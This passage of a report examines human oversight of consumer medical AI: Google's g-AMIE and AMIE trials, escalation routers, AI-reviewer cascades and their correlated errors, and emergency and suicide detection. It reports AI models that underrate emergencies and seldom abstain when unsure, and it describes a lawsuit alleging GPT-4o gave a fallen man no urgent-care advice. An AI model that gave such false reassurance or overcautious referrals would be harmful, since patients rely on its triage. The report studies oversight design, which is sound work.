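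The resulting web page, the *clinician cockpit*, shows the main complaint at the top, the conversation on the left, the note in the middle, and the patient message on the right. The physician can change anything except the conversation, and then either approves the message or sends a standard one asking for a follow-up consultation. The diagnosis and plan reach the patient only if the physician approves them.

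Physicians who used the cockpit found this choice too narrow. In interviews after the trial, they asked for ways to call the patient, order tests, or send the patient to emergency care, including by ambulance. Without these options, a physician who needs one question answered must either approve an incomplete case or ask for a whole new consultation.

### How the researchers tested it

The trial used the format of an objective structured clinical examination, in which actors play patients with prepared symptoms and histories. Half of the 60 scenarios involved conditions that UK guidance expects a physician assistant to diagnose or manage independently, and the other half involved conditions beyond that level.

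An actor played each scenario three times by text chat, once with each of these groups:

- g-AMIE
- 20 primary-care physicians near the start of their careers, with a median of 4.5 years of experience
- 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants, clinicians who often work with some physician supervision, with medians of 8 and 6 years

The human clinicians had to follow the same limits on advice and wrote a SOAP note and a patient message. Twenty more experienced physicians then reviewed the cases in the cockpit, with instructions to act as if they would be responsible for the outcome. After that, 19 independent physicians rated the results. *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (Stutz and Harris, 2025) reports that the actors, reviewers and raters did not know who had conducted each interview. But they may sometimes have guessed, because g-AMIE's notes were much longer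 than the others.

### What the trial found

| Measure (60 scenarios) | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept to the limits on advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Definitely gave individualized advice | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Top diagnosis correct, according to an AI grader | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
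| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

g-AMIE kept to the limits about as often as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants did. The physicians broke them more often, probably because they normally give advice as soon as they have it. One physician told a patient who was asking about epilepsy medication in pregnancy that blood work was on its way, before a reviewer had agreed. g-AMIE's possible lapses were milder, such as remarking that a more detailed log of blood-pressure readings would be helpful. Only one rater judged each conversation, so a few cases could easily have gone the other way, given how often the medical students disagreed.

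g-AMIE also asked about more of the warning signs that the scenario writers considered important, covering 64% of them against 40% and 52% for the human groups. This lead may not carry over to calls with sound and video. When Karthikesalingam and colleagues compared their later system with physicians in simulated video consultations based on 20 scenarios, the physicians did better overall, and particularly at spotting warning signs.

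The decisions that followed were much weaker than the approval rates suggest. Raters judged the reviewer's decision appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's cases, and in 40% and 28% of cases in the human groups. They usually objected to the editing, and in 43% of g-AMIE's cases they thought the reviewer should have edited the patient message differently.

Reviewers judged that about 40% of sections across all three groups needed a clinically important edit, as did half of g-AMIE's plans. They often added missing tests or more urgent care, and they shortened g-AMIE's long notes. But the raters found that editing improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in fewer than 7% of scenarios and made them worse in about 22%, while editing more often helped the human groups.

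Vedadi and colleagues suggest several reasons. g-AMIE's diagnoses were usually good already, so a change could more easily make them worse than better. The reviewers had no training in the task, and some edited with billing or the next doctor in mind, which the raters may not have valued. Some useful edits, such as removing an invented detail, may not have affected the scores. The researchers could find this pattern only because they kept both versions of every note, and companies should log both versions too. The average score doesn't show whether reviewers catch the errors that matter most.

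Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a complete text consultation. That comparison comes from an earlier AMIE study, since no group in this trial held ordinary consultations. Typing is slower than talking, so reviewing might save less time compared with a phone call or visit. A follow-up consultation, which reviewers chose in nearly 7% of g-AMIE's cases, would take more time. Reviewers also found the work mentally demanding, especially the editing, and spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's cases than on the others.

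These results are good evidence that an AI can gather a history, mostly withhold advice, and give a physician a usable draft, but poor evidence that g-AMIE is better than clinicians. The human groups had to interview by text and withhold their opinions, without training in either, and Stutz and Harris warn that the trial probably underestimates them by a wide margin. Actors played the patients, so nobody had an illness that could worsen during the wait. The sixty written scenarios, which had known answers, also left out much of what makes ordinary practice difficult, such as patients with several problems at once. Google paid for the study and employed all its authors.

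### A physician watching live

In the clinic study, 100 patients at a primary-care practice in Boston chatted with AMIE between April and November 2025, up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. A physician watched each chat through a video call with screen sharing, with the physician's own camera and microphone off. Unlike g-AMIE, this version gave its list of possible diagnoses directly to the patient, described as something to discuss at the appointment. Instead of approving the output before the patient saw it, the physician could interrupt the chat.

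Brodeur and colleagues told the supervising physicians to stop a chat if they had an immediate concern about harm to the patient or others, if the AI caused significant distress, if there was potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end the session. After each chat, the physician talked with the patient and corrected any errors.

The physicians stopped none of the 100 chats, but they made remarks to three patients. They asked one about symptoms and ruled out an emergency, and they told another when to seek emergency care. For the third, they corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of the 98 cases the researchers analyzed, and its first choice was right in 56%.

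Zero stops in 100 chats is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, or 30,000 in a million conversations. The clinic had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and those with mental-health complaints. Patients also knew that a physician was watching, which may have made them less likely to argue with the AI or test its limits. As Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients did better than they would have with ordinary care.

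Live supervision occupied a physician for the whole of each chat, including help with logging in, and older patients often needed longer. Screen sharing required a laptop or desktop computer, and about 7% of enrolled patients still couldn't finish because of device problems. Requiring a computer would exclude many users of a consumer product that people mostly use on their phones.

### What delay gains and loses

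Separating the interview from the review avoids most of these problems. The man can answer g-AMIE's questions on his phone at midnight, and the physician can read the case at eight the next morning, between other patients. One physician can handle many cases without waiting for anyone to type. The physician also sees the whole story at once, including facts the patient mentioned only at the end.

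The drawback is that the physician can't step in while the patient is still there. In one of the simulated interviews, a woman with stomach pain mentioned at the end that her vomit had looked like coffee grounds, a possible sign of internal bleeding that normally needs emergency assessment. g-AMIE told her that it "can be a sign of something significant", and that a doctor would review her case and email her instructions. She asked whether it could be cancer, and got the same answer. The draft note called for an urgent examination of her stomach, and the reviewer added safety advice to her message. But this all happened after the conversation, and a real patient could have been bleeding at home while the message waited for review.

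A supervisor watching live could have told her at once to go to the hospital. The rule against individualized advice makes the delay more dangerous because, read literally, it allows only the physician to say "Go to the emergency department." A product that uses delayed review therefore needs an exception for emergencies, with wording that clinicians approve in advance.

Some companies use arrangements between prior approval and retrospective review. Mo, an AI chat from the telehealth platform Alan, assigns each conversation to a general practitioner, who must rate every reply within 15 minutes and can edit replies or take over. Doctors can therefore correct errors quickly, but one must be available throughout the day. Included Health (2026), a US healthcare company, tested an assistant that sorts questions as standard, high-risk or emergency, and passes riskier ones to clinicians. During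 a seven-week pilot covering half its patients, staff reviewed every clinical conversation daily. Patients with standard questions got instant answers, which staff reviewed afterwards.

A mixed design would probably work best for the man's question about lisinopril. The AI can collect his history without a physician present, and the diagnosis can wait an hour for approval. If he mentions palpitations, or asks whether to skip tonight's dose, he should talk to a clinician at once.

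No trial has yet compared live and delayed supervision in real patients. In *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced a US trial with Included Health to compare conversational AI with standard clinical practice, and Google reported in June that it had started. The trial could show whether AI-supported care helps patients, but to learn how much a delay harms them, researchers would also have to vary how soon a physician sees the case.

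## Deciding at run time which cases go to a person

A release gate can hold a draft, but the product also needs a *router*, software that chooses which drafts to hold. Every output in the higher oversight tiers waits for approval, so the router only has to choose in the lower tiers. There it has to find the few answers that need a person's review, usually within seconds.

### How the router works

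Suppose the man with high potassium now has a bladder infection and asks whether he can take trimethoprim, a common antibiotic, with his lisinopril. Trimethoprim can also raise potassium, and the two drugs together can raise it dangerously. The router handles the AI's draft answer in four steps:

1. It applies the fixed rules, which include the hard stops and the tiers that require approval. If a rule applies, the later steps can't overturn it.
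2. It estimates how much harm a wrong answer could do. Pharmacists could write a list of dangerous drug pairs in advance, and this pair would be on it.
3. It estimates confidence, meaning how likely the draft is to be right.
4. It combines the two estimates and then releases the answer, adds an automated check, or escalates. The check might be a second AI model or a search of a drug-interaction database.

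The rules come first because they still work when the AI misjudges a case, and because clinicians can read and test them before launch. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) also proposes a core of fixed clinical rules with AI models layered on top. But rules only cover what their writers foresaw. A rule triggered by the word "palpitations" could miss a man who writes that his heart is doing somersaults, so the router needs the estimates as well.

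### When a review is worth its cost

Four quantities determine whether a person should see a draft:

- *p* is the chance that the draft is wrong.
- *L* is the size of the harm if it is wrong.
- *d* is the chance that the reviewer catches the error and corrects it.
- *c* is the cost of the review, including any harm from the delay.

If the product releases the draft unreviewed, the average harm is p × L. If a reviewer checks it first, only the missed errors do harm, so the average falls to p × (1 − d) × L, but the product pays c every time. Review is therefore worthwhile when

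p × (1 − d) × L + c < p × L,

which simplifies to

p × L × d > c.

The left side is the harm that a review prevents on average. The table applies the rule to two answers, with invented figures throughout.

| | Sleep tip | Drug-interaction answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error (p) | 5% | 1% |
| Harm if wrong (L) | $10 | $50,000 |
| Chance that the reviewer catches the error (d) | 80% | 80% |
| Harm prevented on average (p × L × d) | $0.40 | $400 |
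| Cost of review (c) | $15 | $15 |
| Decision | Release | Escalate |

The sleep tip is five times as likely to be wrong as the drug answer, but reviewing it would cost almost 40 times what the review would save. A router that escalated every answer with less than 97% confidence would make the wrong decision on both, sending the sleep tip to a clinician and releasing the drug answer without review.

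Many research systems still treat all errors alike. In Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, a small model answers first, a larger model takes over if confidence is low, and a human gets the cases that remain too uncertain. Fanconi and van der Schaar tune the system to minimize the sum of its error rate, its computing cost, and a fixed penalty for each case that goes to a human. Ignoring computing cost, human review lowers this sum only when the chance of error exceeds the penalty. With their penalty of 0.1, neither answer in the table would qualify for review, and with a penalty of 0.03, only the sleep tip would.

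Their formula simplifies the escalation rule by assuming that every error does the same harm and that the human is always right. Those assumptions are reasonable for the exam questions they used. They trace the idea to C. K. Chow's work in the 1950s on machines that read printed characters. Misreading one letter does about as much harm as misreading another, but the harm from medical errors varies far more.

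Putting a price on harm is uncomfortable and imprecise, but even a large error in the price often leaves the decision unchanged. The drug answer would still go to a reviewer if the harm were $2,000 instead of $50,000. The rule also assumes that reviewers never spoil a good draft, although edits in Google's g-AMIE trial made diagnoses worse more often than they improved them. A company that finds this problem should add the damage from such edits to c.

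When the queue is long, each new case sent for review also delays the others, so the rule would send fewer cases to people on the busiest days. This is sensible for borderline cases but dangerous if answers about harmful drug combinations go out unreviewed. The fixed rules therefore have to specify which cases always go to a person, however long the queue is.

### Estimating the chance of error

It is hard to estimate the chance that a single answer is wrong. The obvious way is to use the AI's own confidence, but this is useful only if the model is *calibrated*, meaning that, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. If the model is overconfident, some errors won't be sent for review, and if it is underconfident, reviewers will get cases that don't need them.

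Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, review earlier measurements and conclude that a medical model's reported confidence carries little information about whether the model is right. They attribute this partly to training steps that make a model more accurate and useful but also inflate its confidence. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that the reliability of confidence estimates depends on the clinical specialty and the type of question. A confidence threshold that works for skin problems could therefore fail for heart drugs. Researcher Maximin Lange told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that models gave recommendations for patients unlike any in their training with the same confidence score as for textbook cases.

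Engineers can try to correct the scores. Fanconi and van der Schaar asked a model whether an answer was correct, compared the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no", and adjusted the result using 100 questions with known answers. When the larger model did the checking, the method more than doubled the accuracy gained per unit of extra computing on easy school-science questions, but it brought no clear gain on medical exam questions. Their models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters, so current ones may do better.

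Tang and Chen instead trained a model to give a probability for every option on a fixed list, and compared it with a version of the same model that wrote its answers as text. Accuracy was similar, but in three of four kinds of medical-image task, scoring the options reduced the mismatch between reported probabilities and actual results by a factor of 9 to 126. The text version did better at counting cells. Scoring options could suit a narrow question such as "Is this drug pair dangerous?", but a paragraph of advice has no fixed list of options to score.

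A company can also measure error rates by having clinicians audit answers of each type. This avoids relying on the model's own estimate of its accuracy, but it takes a lot of data for dangerous questions. With the invented figures above, the drug answer could skip review only if its chance of error were below about 1 in 2,700. To be reasonably sure of that, clinicians would have to audit roughly 8,000 such answers without finding an error, and they might never see that many for a rare drug pair.

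### When models decline to answer

In principle, a model could do this work instead of the router by declining to answer when it is unsure. Current models do this poorly. *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) found that models often answer even when they have an explicit option to abstain.

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowing When to Abstain* that an accurate medical model can still be bad at abstaining. When they gave Qwen3-14B the option to abstain and a few worked examples, it answered 62% of questions correctly, abstained on about 1%, and got more than a third wrong. Without the examples, it abstained on 22% but was right only 37% of the time.

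Abstaining also covers two situations that need different responses. If the man hasn't said how much trimethoprim he is taking, the product should ask him. If he has given every relevant fact and the answer is still uncertain, a clinician should decide. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested whether models can tell these situations apart, using 50 synthetic patients, each described at four stages of completeness. The models could diagnose, ask for one more fact, or defer to a clinician.

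The three models did not all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 situations. In the complete cases, where there was no more information to reveal, Qwen 3.8 27B still asked for more half the time, while Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis 92% of the time. A company that changes its model could therefore change how many cases reach its clinicians, even if its escalation rules stay the same.

Yang and Wu also compared Qwen with a version that could only diagnose or abstain. With its extra options, Qwen corrected the diagnosis or deferred the case in 14 of the 32 cases that the restricted version got wrong. But it no longer correctly diagnosed 43 of the 105 cases that the restricted version got right. It also made new mistakes, so the overall rate of wrong diagnoses barely changed. Nobody had labeled which cases a clinician should have seen, so the test can't show which model deferred best.

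Developers can also train a separate program to make this choice. *L2D-Clinical* (2026) uses labeled examples to learn when to pass a medical text to a larger model. A new product has few such examples, and its early users may need the program most. *DoC* (2026) trains a model to follow a conversation between a clinician and a patient and learn when to commit to a diagnosis. In that paper, "defer" means waiting to hear more, not bringing in another person.

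When a router hands a case to a reviewer, the message should name the danger, for example "possible dangerous rise in potassium", instead of only reporting that the AI's prediction was uncertain. In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025), 259 clinicians diagnosed hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, sometimes with an AI that withheld its less reliable predictions. When clinicians learned that the AI had abstained, they missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments than clinicians with no AI input. Some may have taken the abstention as a sign that nothing was wrong.

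### Tiered Agentic Oversight

Some researchers want other AI models to do most of the checking. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built TAO, a system that imitates how a nurse passes a case to a physician and then a specialist. Its "tiers" are levels of AI reviewer, unrelated to oversight tiers.

One AI model reads the case and picks the kinds of expertise it needs, such as a pharmacist or a cardiologist. Another assigns each role to a level. There are at most three agents at level 1, two at level 2 and one at level 3. All of them are general-purpose language models with instructions to play a role. Each agent returns four things:

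- A risk level: low, medium, high or critical
- Its confidence in that risk assessment, from 0 to 1
- A written rationale
- An escalation flag, set to 1 if the case should go up and 0 if not

Agents at the same level can also discuss the case and agree on a joint flag. TAO proposes escalation if the joint flag is 1 or if any one agent's flag is 1, even if the other agents disagree. The risk and confidence scores have no numerical threshold and affect the result only through the agents' reasoning.

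The next level can then accept the case or send it back down with feedback. Level 2 accepted 85% of the cases from level 1, and level 3 accepted 70% of those from level 2. The system can't recruit new specialists at this stage, even if the discussion shows that it needs one. At the end, another agent reads all the opinions and writes the final assessment.

Letting an upper level refuse cases keeps weak alarms from filling its queue, but a mistaken refusal could stop a dangerous case before any human learns of it. In a consumer product, it would be safer to let AI reviewers refuse cases meant for other AI reviewers, but never cases that a rule sends to a person.

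Kim and colleagues compared TAO with single models and other multi-agent systems on five sets of safety questions. The table gives four of the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Test | TAO | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate replies to difficult medical prompts | 64.6% | 60.6% |
| Triage choices that match a given ethical principle | 62.0% | 57.1% |
| Multiple-choice questions on physical and mental health | 92.0% | 91.3% |
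| Resistance to misleading images | 90.3% | 89.2% |

The last two leads are smaller than the margins of error that Kim and colleagues report. The fifth test, MedSafetyBench, measures replies to unethical medical requests. Its results are hard to interpret because Kim and colleagues define the score as a measure of harmfulness, on which lower is safer, but treat higher scores as better. None of the five tests measured whether the right cases reached a human.

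The extra discussion also takes time. With the faster Gemini 2.0 Flash, TAO took about 19 seconds per case, compared with less than 4 seconds for a single model.

Kim and colleagues tested the system with agents removed one level at a time. Performance fell most without level 1 and least without level 3. They conclude that the first screen matters most, which makes sense because cases that level 1 clears never reach the later levels. However, the level 1 test removed three agents and the level 3 test removed only one, which may explain part of the difference. These tests also used MedSafetyBench, whose scoring is unclear.

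TAO's agents tended to be more confident when the system requested human help than when it didn't, and most cases with confidence above 0.9 were rated high or critical risk. The score measures confidence in the risk assessment, so an agent can be 95% sure that a case is dangerous and still be unsure how to handle it. A router that escalated only on low confidence would have missed many of the cases for which TAO requested help.

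Six doctors then worked through 20 triage scenarios. They first made their own choices, then reviewed TAO's reasoning and gave feedback. TAO chose correctly in 8 scenarios (40%) without their feedback and 12 (60%) with it. The doctors alone averaged about 52%. The feedback corrected four of TAO's mistakes and didn't turn any correct answers into wrong ones.

This is a promising result from a very small study. If feedback made no difference, four changes would still all go the same way about one time in eight. "Correct" meant choosing the option that fitted a target principle, such as fairness, so the scores don't measure how well TAO judges medical urgency. The doctors reviewed every scenario, so the study tested their feedback but not how well TAO chooses which cases to send them. They agreed moderately on whether human oversight was necessary, but hardly at all on whether TAO had dealt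 with the main safety risks.

### Putting a stronger model before the human

Zabolotnii and colleagues would use AI models of increasing strength. Cheap models sort the messages, mid-range models screen them for problems, and the strongest models judge the risky or ambiguous ones. A person sees only the high-stakes cases that remain. They argue that without the strongest models, false alarms from the screening would overwhelm the reviewers.

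Filtering flags through a stronger model would give reviewers less to read, but under the escalation rule it can lose more than it saves. Suppose a screening model flags 100 drug-interaction answers, of which 10 are dangerously wrong, and a stronger model clears 80 of the 100, including one of the dangerous ones. At the invented prices above, skipping 80 reviews saves $1,200, but skipping the review of the dangerous answer causes $40,000 of harm on average. The stronger model would be worth using only if it made that mistake less than once in 33 such batches. For flags about sleep tips, the same filter would almost always be worthwhile.

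TAO's results also suggest a different order. When Kim and colleagues put their strongest models at level 1 and weaker ones above, the system was almost as safe as one that used the strongest models at every level, and safer than one that started with the weakest. Cheap screening saves the most money where the volume is highest, but mistakes there are also the hardest to recover from.

Every such design assumes that the second model will notice what the first one missed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how much protection this removes. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that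 both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors were independent, both would accept only 0.5% of false claims. If the weaker model also made every error the better one made, both would accept 5%, and the weaker model would add nothing. Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.25 between models' text answers. If the two models' errors had that correlation, both would accept 2.1% of false claims. The second model would still help, but the pair would miss about four times as many false claims as they would if their errors were independent.

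Buying the second model from another company may not help much. The researchers tested 15 models on simple true-or-false claims, reading the models' judgments from their internal signals. With one way of reading the signals, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading them, the share rose slightly. Each model's accuracy mattered more than whether the two came from different families. The researchers warn that errors may overlap further when one model judges another's writing, as it would in a health product.

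*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar problem outside medicine. Language models that graded work against written criteria made nearly all the same confident errors as a cheaper, specialized grader, so passing cases from that grader to a language model gained little.

A check for contradictions can reveal some shared errors without anyone knowing the right answer. The router could ask two models separately whether "This man can safely take trimethoprim" is true, and then whether "This man cannot safely take trimethoprim" is true. If both models accept both statements, they share an error, and the case should go to a person. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, this method exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that two models had accepted in their text answers. It can't expose a false claim if both models accept it and reject its opposite. Adding a drug-interaction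 database would help because it doesn't depend on a language model's judgment, although it can be incomplete or out of date.

The man's question about trimethoprim would still need a human reviewer even after a good automated check. If the check caught 80% of errors, the chance of a wrong answer would fall from 1% to 0.2%, and a $15 review would still prevent $80 of harm on average. This assumes that the reviewer catches the remaining errors as easily as the others, which may be optimistic if they are subtler. The router should therefore use a second model to send more drug answers to a person, but not to cancel a review that the rules require.

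## Emergencies and suicidal crises

In a medical emergency or suicidal crisis, the product has to act at once and bring in a reviewer at the same time. A draft answer about trimethoprim can wait ten minutes for a reviewer, but ten minutes could be too long if the man with high potassium writes that his heart has been fluttering since the morning and he now feels faint. A suicidal crisis can also turn into an attempt within minutes.

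### Acting before the review

Software should check each message for signs of an emergency before the AI drafts a reply, using the same records and earlier messages that it uses to set the tier. Either a fixed rule or a language model should be able to trigger a hard stop on its own.

The product then replaces its ordinary answer with emergency instructions that clinicians have already approved, such as "Call 911 now. Don't drive yourself." These should come before any further questions, such as whether the man is alone.

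Next, the product connects him with a live person, in his case the emergency dispatcher and perhaps a nurse who stays in the chat until the ambulance arrives. For someone in the US who is thinking about suicide, the connection is usually to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, which takes calls and texts. A button that starts the call is better than a phone number at the end of a long paragraph.

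Meanwhile, a reviewer opens the case and can phone the man, pass on facts the AI missed, or tell him the alarm was false. Only the reviewer should be able to cancel the alarm, because a frightened user may try to persuade the AI to cancel it by saying the fluttering has stopped.

A hard stop ends automated medical advice, but it shouldn't close the chat. Someone who has just written about suicide could take a closed chat as a rejection. Until a person joins, the AI can keep to a narrow script, asking whether the user is in immediate danger and repeating the offer of help.

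### How ChatGPT Health rated emergencies

None of this works if the software doesn't recognize the emergency. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the product within days of its January launch. Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care.

The study tested ChatGPT Health on 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine. Each scenario had two versions, one with only the patient's symptoms and history and one that added findings such as lab results and vital signs. The researchers also varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether the patient repeated someone else's mistaken opinion, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious." For each of the resulting 960 prompts, ChatGPT Health had to choose between monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks,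 seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department. Three physicians set the correct level from published guidelines. Half the cases had one right answer, and the other half had two acceptable ones.

In 33 of 64 replies to clear emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. All 64 replies concerned either a severe asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood, but Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) presented the result as a rate for emergencies in general. The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies separately.

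| Emergency | Replies | Rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 16 | 15 |
| Asthma attack, with test results | 16 | 13 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 | 0 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, with test results | 16 | 5 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta | 128 | 0 |

The rate across all six illnesses is 17%, but it would have been different with another choice of illnesses, so the pattern matters more. ChatGPT Health recognized emergencies with classic signs but often missed the asthma attack, where the danger lay in how the illness was developing. In one explanation, it correctly described a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of poor breathing, but concluded that the findings didn't prove immediate respiratory failure. A patient who is about to go into respiratory failure needs help before the failure can be proven.

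In the borderline cases, other people's opinions also raised the share of replies that changed level from 3% to 13%, although nearly all the changed replies stayed within the range the physicians accepted.

The researchers tested the product's response to suicidal thoughts with 14 versions of seven scenarios. A "Help is available" banner with a link to 988 appeared for only 4 of the 14 versions. One scenario involved a 27-year-old who had thought about a specific method of suicide. The banner appeared in all 16 replies when the prompt gave only his symptoms, but in none when the prompt added normal lab results, which don't make suicidal thoughts any less dangerous. The banner also appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had.

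Every reply about the 27-year-old, even those without the banner, recommended care within 24 to 48 hours, which the physicians considered acceptable. But he might have needed someone to talk to that night, and the banner would have offered that. The effect of the lab results is especially worrying because ChatGPT Health invites users to connect this kind of data.

OpenAI told *The Guardian* that it welcomed independent research but that the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. It also said that it keeps updating the model. The objection about typical use has some merit, because the prompt demanded a single choice, while in an ordinary chat the AI could ask about the man's breathing or tell him when to stop waiting and call an ambulance. But the patients in the test described their symptoms clearly, whereas Ramaswamy and colleagues point to research in which real users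 left out symptoms and misapplied good advice. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, calls real-world triage the litmus test and thinks that human clinicians still do it better.

Newer models seem to do better with breathing problems. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 rated the urgency too low in 4 of 50 high-risk replies, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. The cases were different from those in the January test, so the results don't show how much ChatGPT has improved. With 50 replies, ChatGPT-5.5's true rate of underrating urgency could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%.

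The results for suicidal crises are less encouraging. *Large language models for late-life depression* reports that ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 replies, Gemini in 8, and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in 4. A company therefore cannot rely on the model to provide the crisis line, and separate software should display it whenever the conversation meets the conditions clinicians have set.

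### Missed emergencies and false alarms

A more sensitive detector would catch more emergencies but also raise more false alarms. Suppose that one in 1,000 health conversations involves a real emergency, and that a detector catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would catch 950 emergencies, miss 50, and raise 9,990 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 12 would be real.

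Whether that is acceptable depends on what an alarm does. Showing a crisis line to 11 people who don't need it is a small price for reaching one who does. Sending the police to 11 homes for no reason is not. The evidence needed should therefore rise with the harm that a mistake would do, as in this possible arrangement:

| Response | Harm from a false alarm | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Show emergency instructions or a crisis line | Worry, and perhaps a needless emergency visit | Software, on fairly weak evidence |
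| Offer a nurse or crisis counselor in the chat | Staff time | Software makes the offer, and the user accepts or declines |
| Alert a contact whom the user chose | Loss of privacy, and perhaps a damaged relationship | A trained reviewer |
| Send emergency services | A frightening visit, which may involve the police | A clinician, after trying to reach the user |

Needless emergency visits cost patients money and make sicker people wait longer. In 83 of 128 replies about problems that people could manage at home, ChatGPT Health recommended more care than necessary, usually a scheduled doctor's visit. It sent none of these patients to the emergency department, so Digital Health was wrong to report that it told 64.8% of "safe individuals" to seek immediate care. In this test, the product was too cautious about sore throats and not cautious enough about asthma. Changing one overall threshold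 would reduce one of these errors but increase the other, so better detection requires distinguishing the cases more accurately. In the later respiratory test, ChatGPT-5.5 rated urgency too low in 7 of 150 replies and too high in 8, so a model can keep both kinds of error fairly rare.

Human review intrudes on users' privacy even when the crisis is real. People tell chatbots things that they haven't told their families, partly because they think nobody else is reading. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that staff at outside companies read millions of conversations without users' consent. The case shows how people may react when they learn that someone has been reading their conversations, though it isn't specifically about crisis review.

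Some users will stop mentioning suicide if they think doing so could lead to a police visit. A company would find this hard to measure, because these users leave no message to flag, and a fall in alarms could look like an improvement. The company can reduce the problem by explaining, before a crisis, who may read a conversation and what that person can do.

Staffing also limits human review. If each of OpenAI's 300 million weekly health users had one conversation a week, the detector above would raise almost 3.3 million alarms. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 6,800 people working full time. Companies will probably use software to choose which alarms a person sees first, and the on-screen instructions have to be good enough for users who wait longer.

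### Who reads a conversation flagged for self-harm

In May 2026, OpenAI began to let adult users choose one other adult for ChatGPT to alert if the user seems to be at serious risk of self-harm. In the process described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the contact has to accept an invitation within a week. If automated monitoring detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. A small team of "specially trained people" then reviews the situation. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, the contact gets an email, text message or app notification.

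The alert says only that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, and asks the contact to check in. It includes no transcript or details of the chat. OpenAI reviews every alert before sending it and aims to finish the review in under an hour, but acknowledges that an alert may not reflect exactly what the user is going through. The announcement doesn't say whether the reviewers are clinicians, how often they meet the one-hour target, or how many alerts they reject.

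Although an hour is fast for a service of this size, it is slow for someone in immediate danger, so the crisis line has to provide urgent help, with the contact as a second layer. Warning the user first respects their choice and may lead them to call the contact themselves, but it may also lead someone determined to avoid help to stop typing. The feature is voluntary, so it can't reach people who never set it up, and the most isolated users may have nobody to choose.

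Under a separate arrangement for teenagers, a parent with a linked account can receive an alert about signs of acute distress. OpenAI said in August 2025 that, to respect users' privacy, it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, although it might refer cases where a user posed an imminent threat to others. In September 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the user's parents, and would contact the authorities if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent.

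Anthropic described a lighter approach for its chatbot Claude in December 2025. A small separate AI model looks for signs of suicide risk and displays a banner that offers a helpline or a chat with a trained person, which the user can accept or decline.

Trusted Contact covers only self-harm. OpenAI describes no team that would review the case within an hour if the man with high potassium told ChatGPT he felt faint. ChatGPT might well rightly advise him to call an ambulance, but nobody would check whether he did. Included Health's assistant comes closer to the process he needs because it passes riskier questions to clinicians, but Included Health already employs those clinicians.

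### Winters v. OpenAI

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and Altman in a California court in July 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o, an older model, diagnosed him with a nervous system disorder and advised him to stay in his recliner and limit his movement while he had repeated dizzy spells. On June 10, 2025, unable to walk, he sent it a photograph from the floor. He alleges that it explained how to scoot back to the chair instead of telling him to get urgent medical help.

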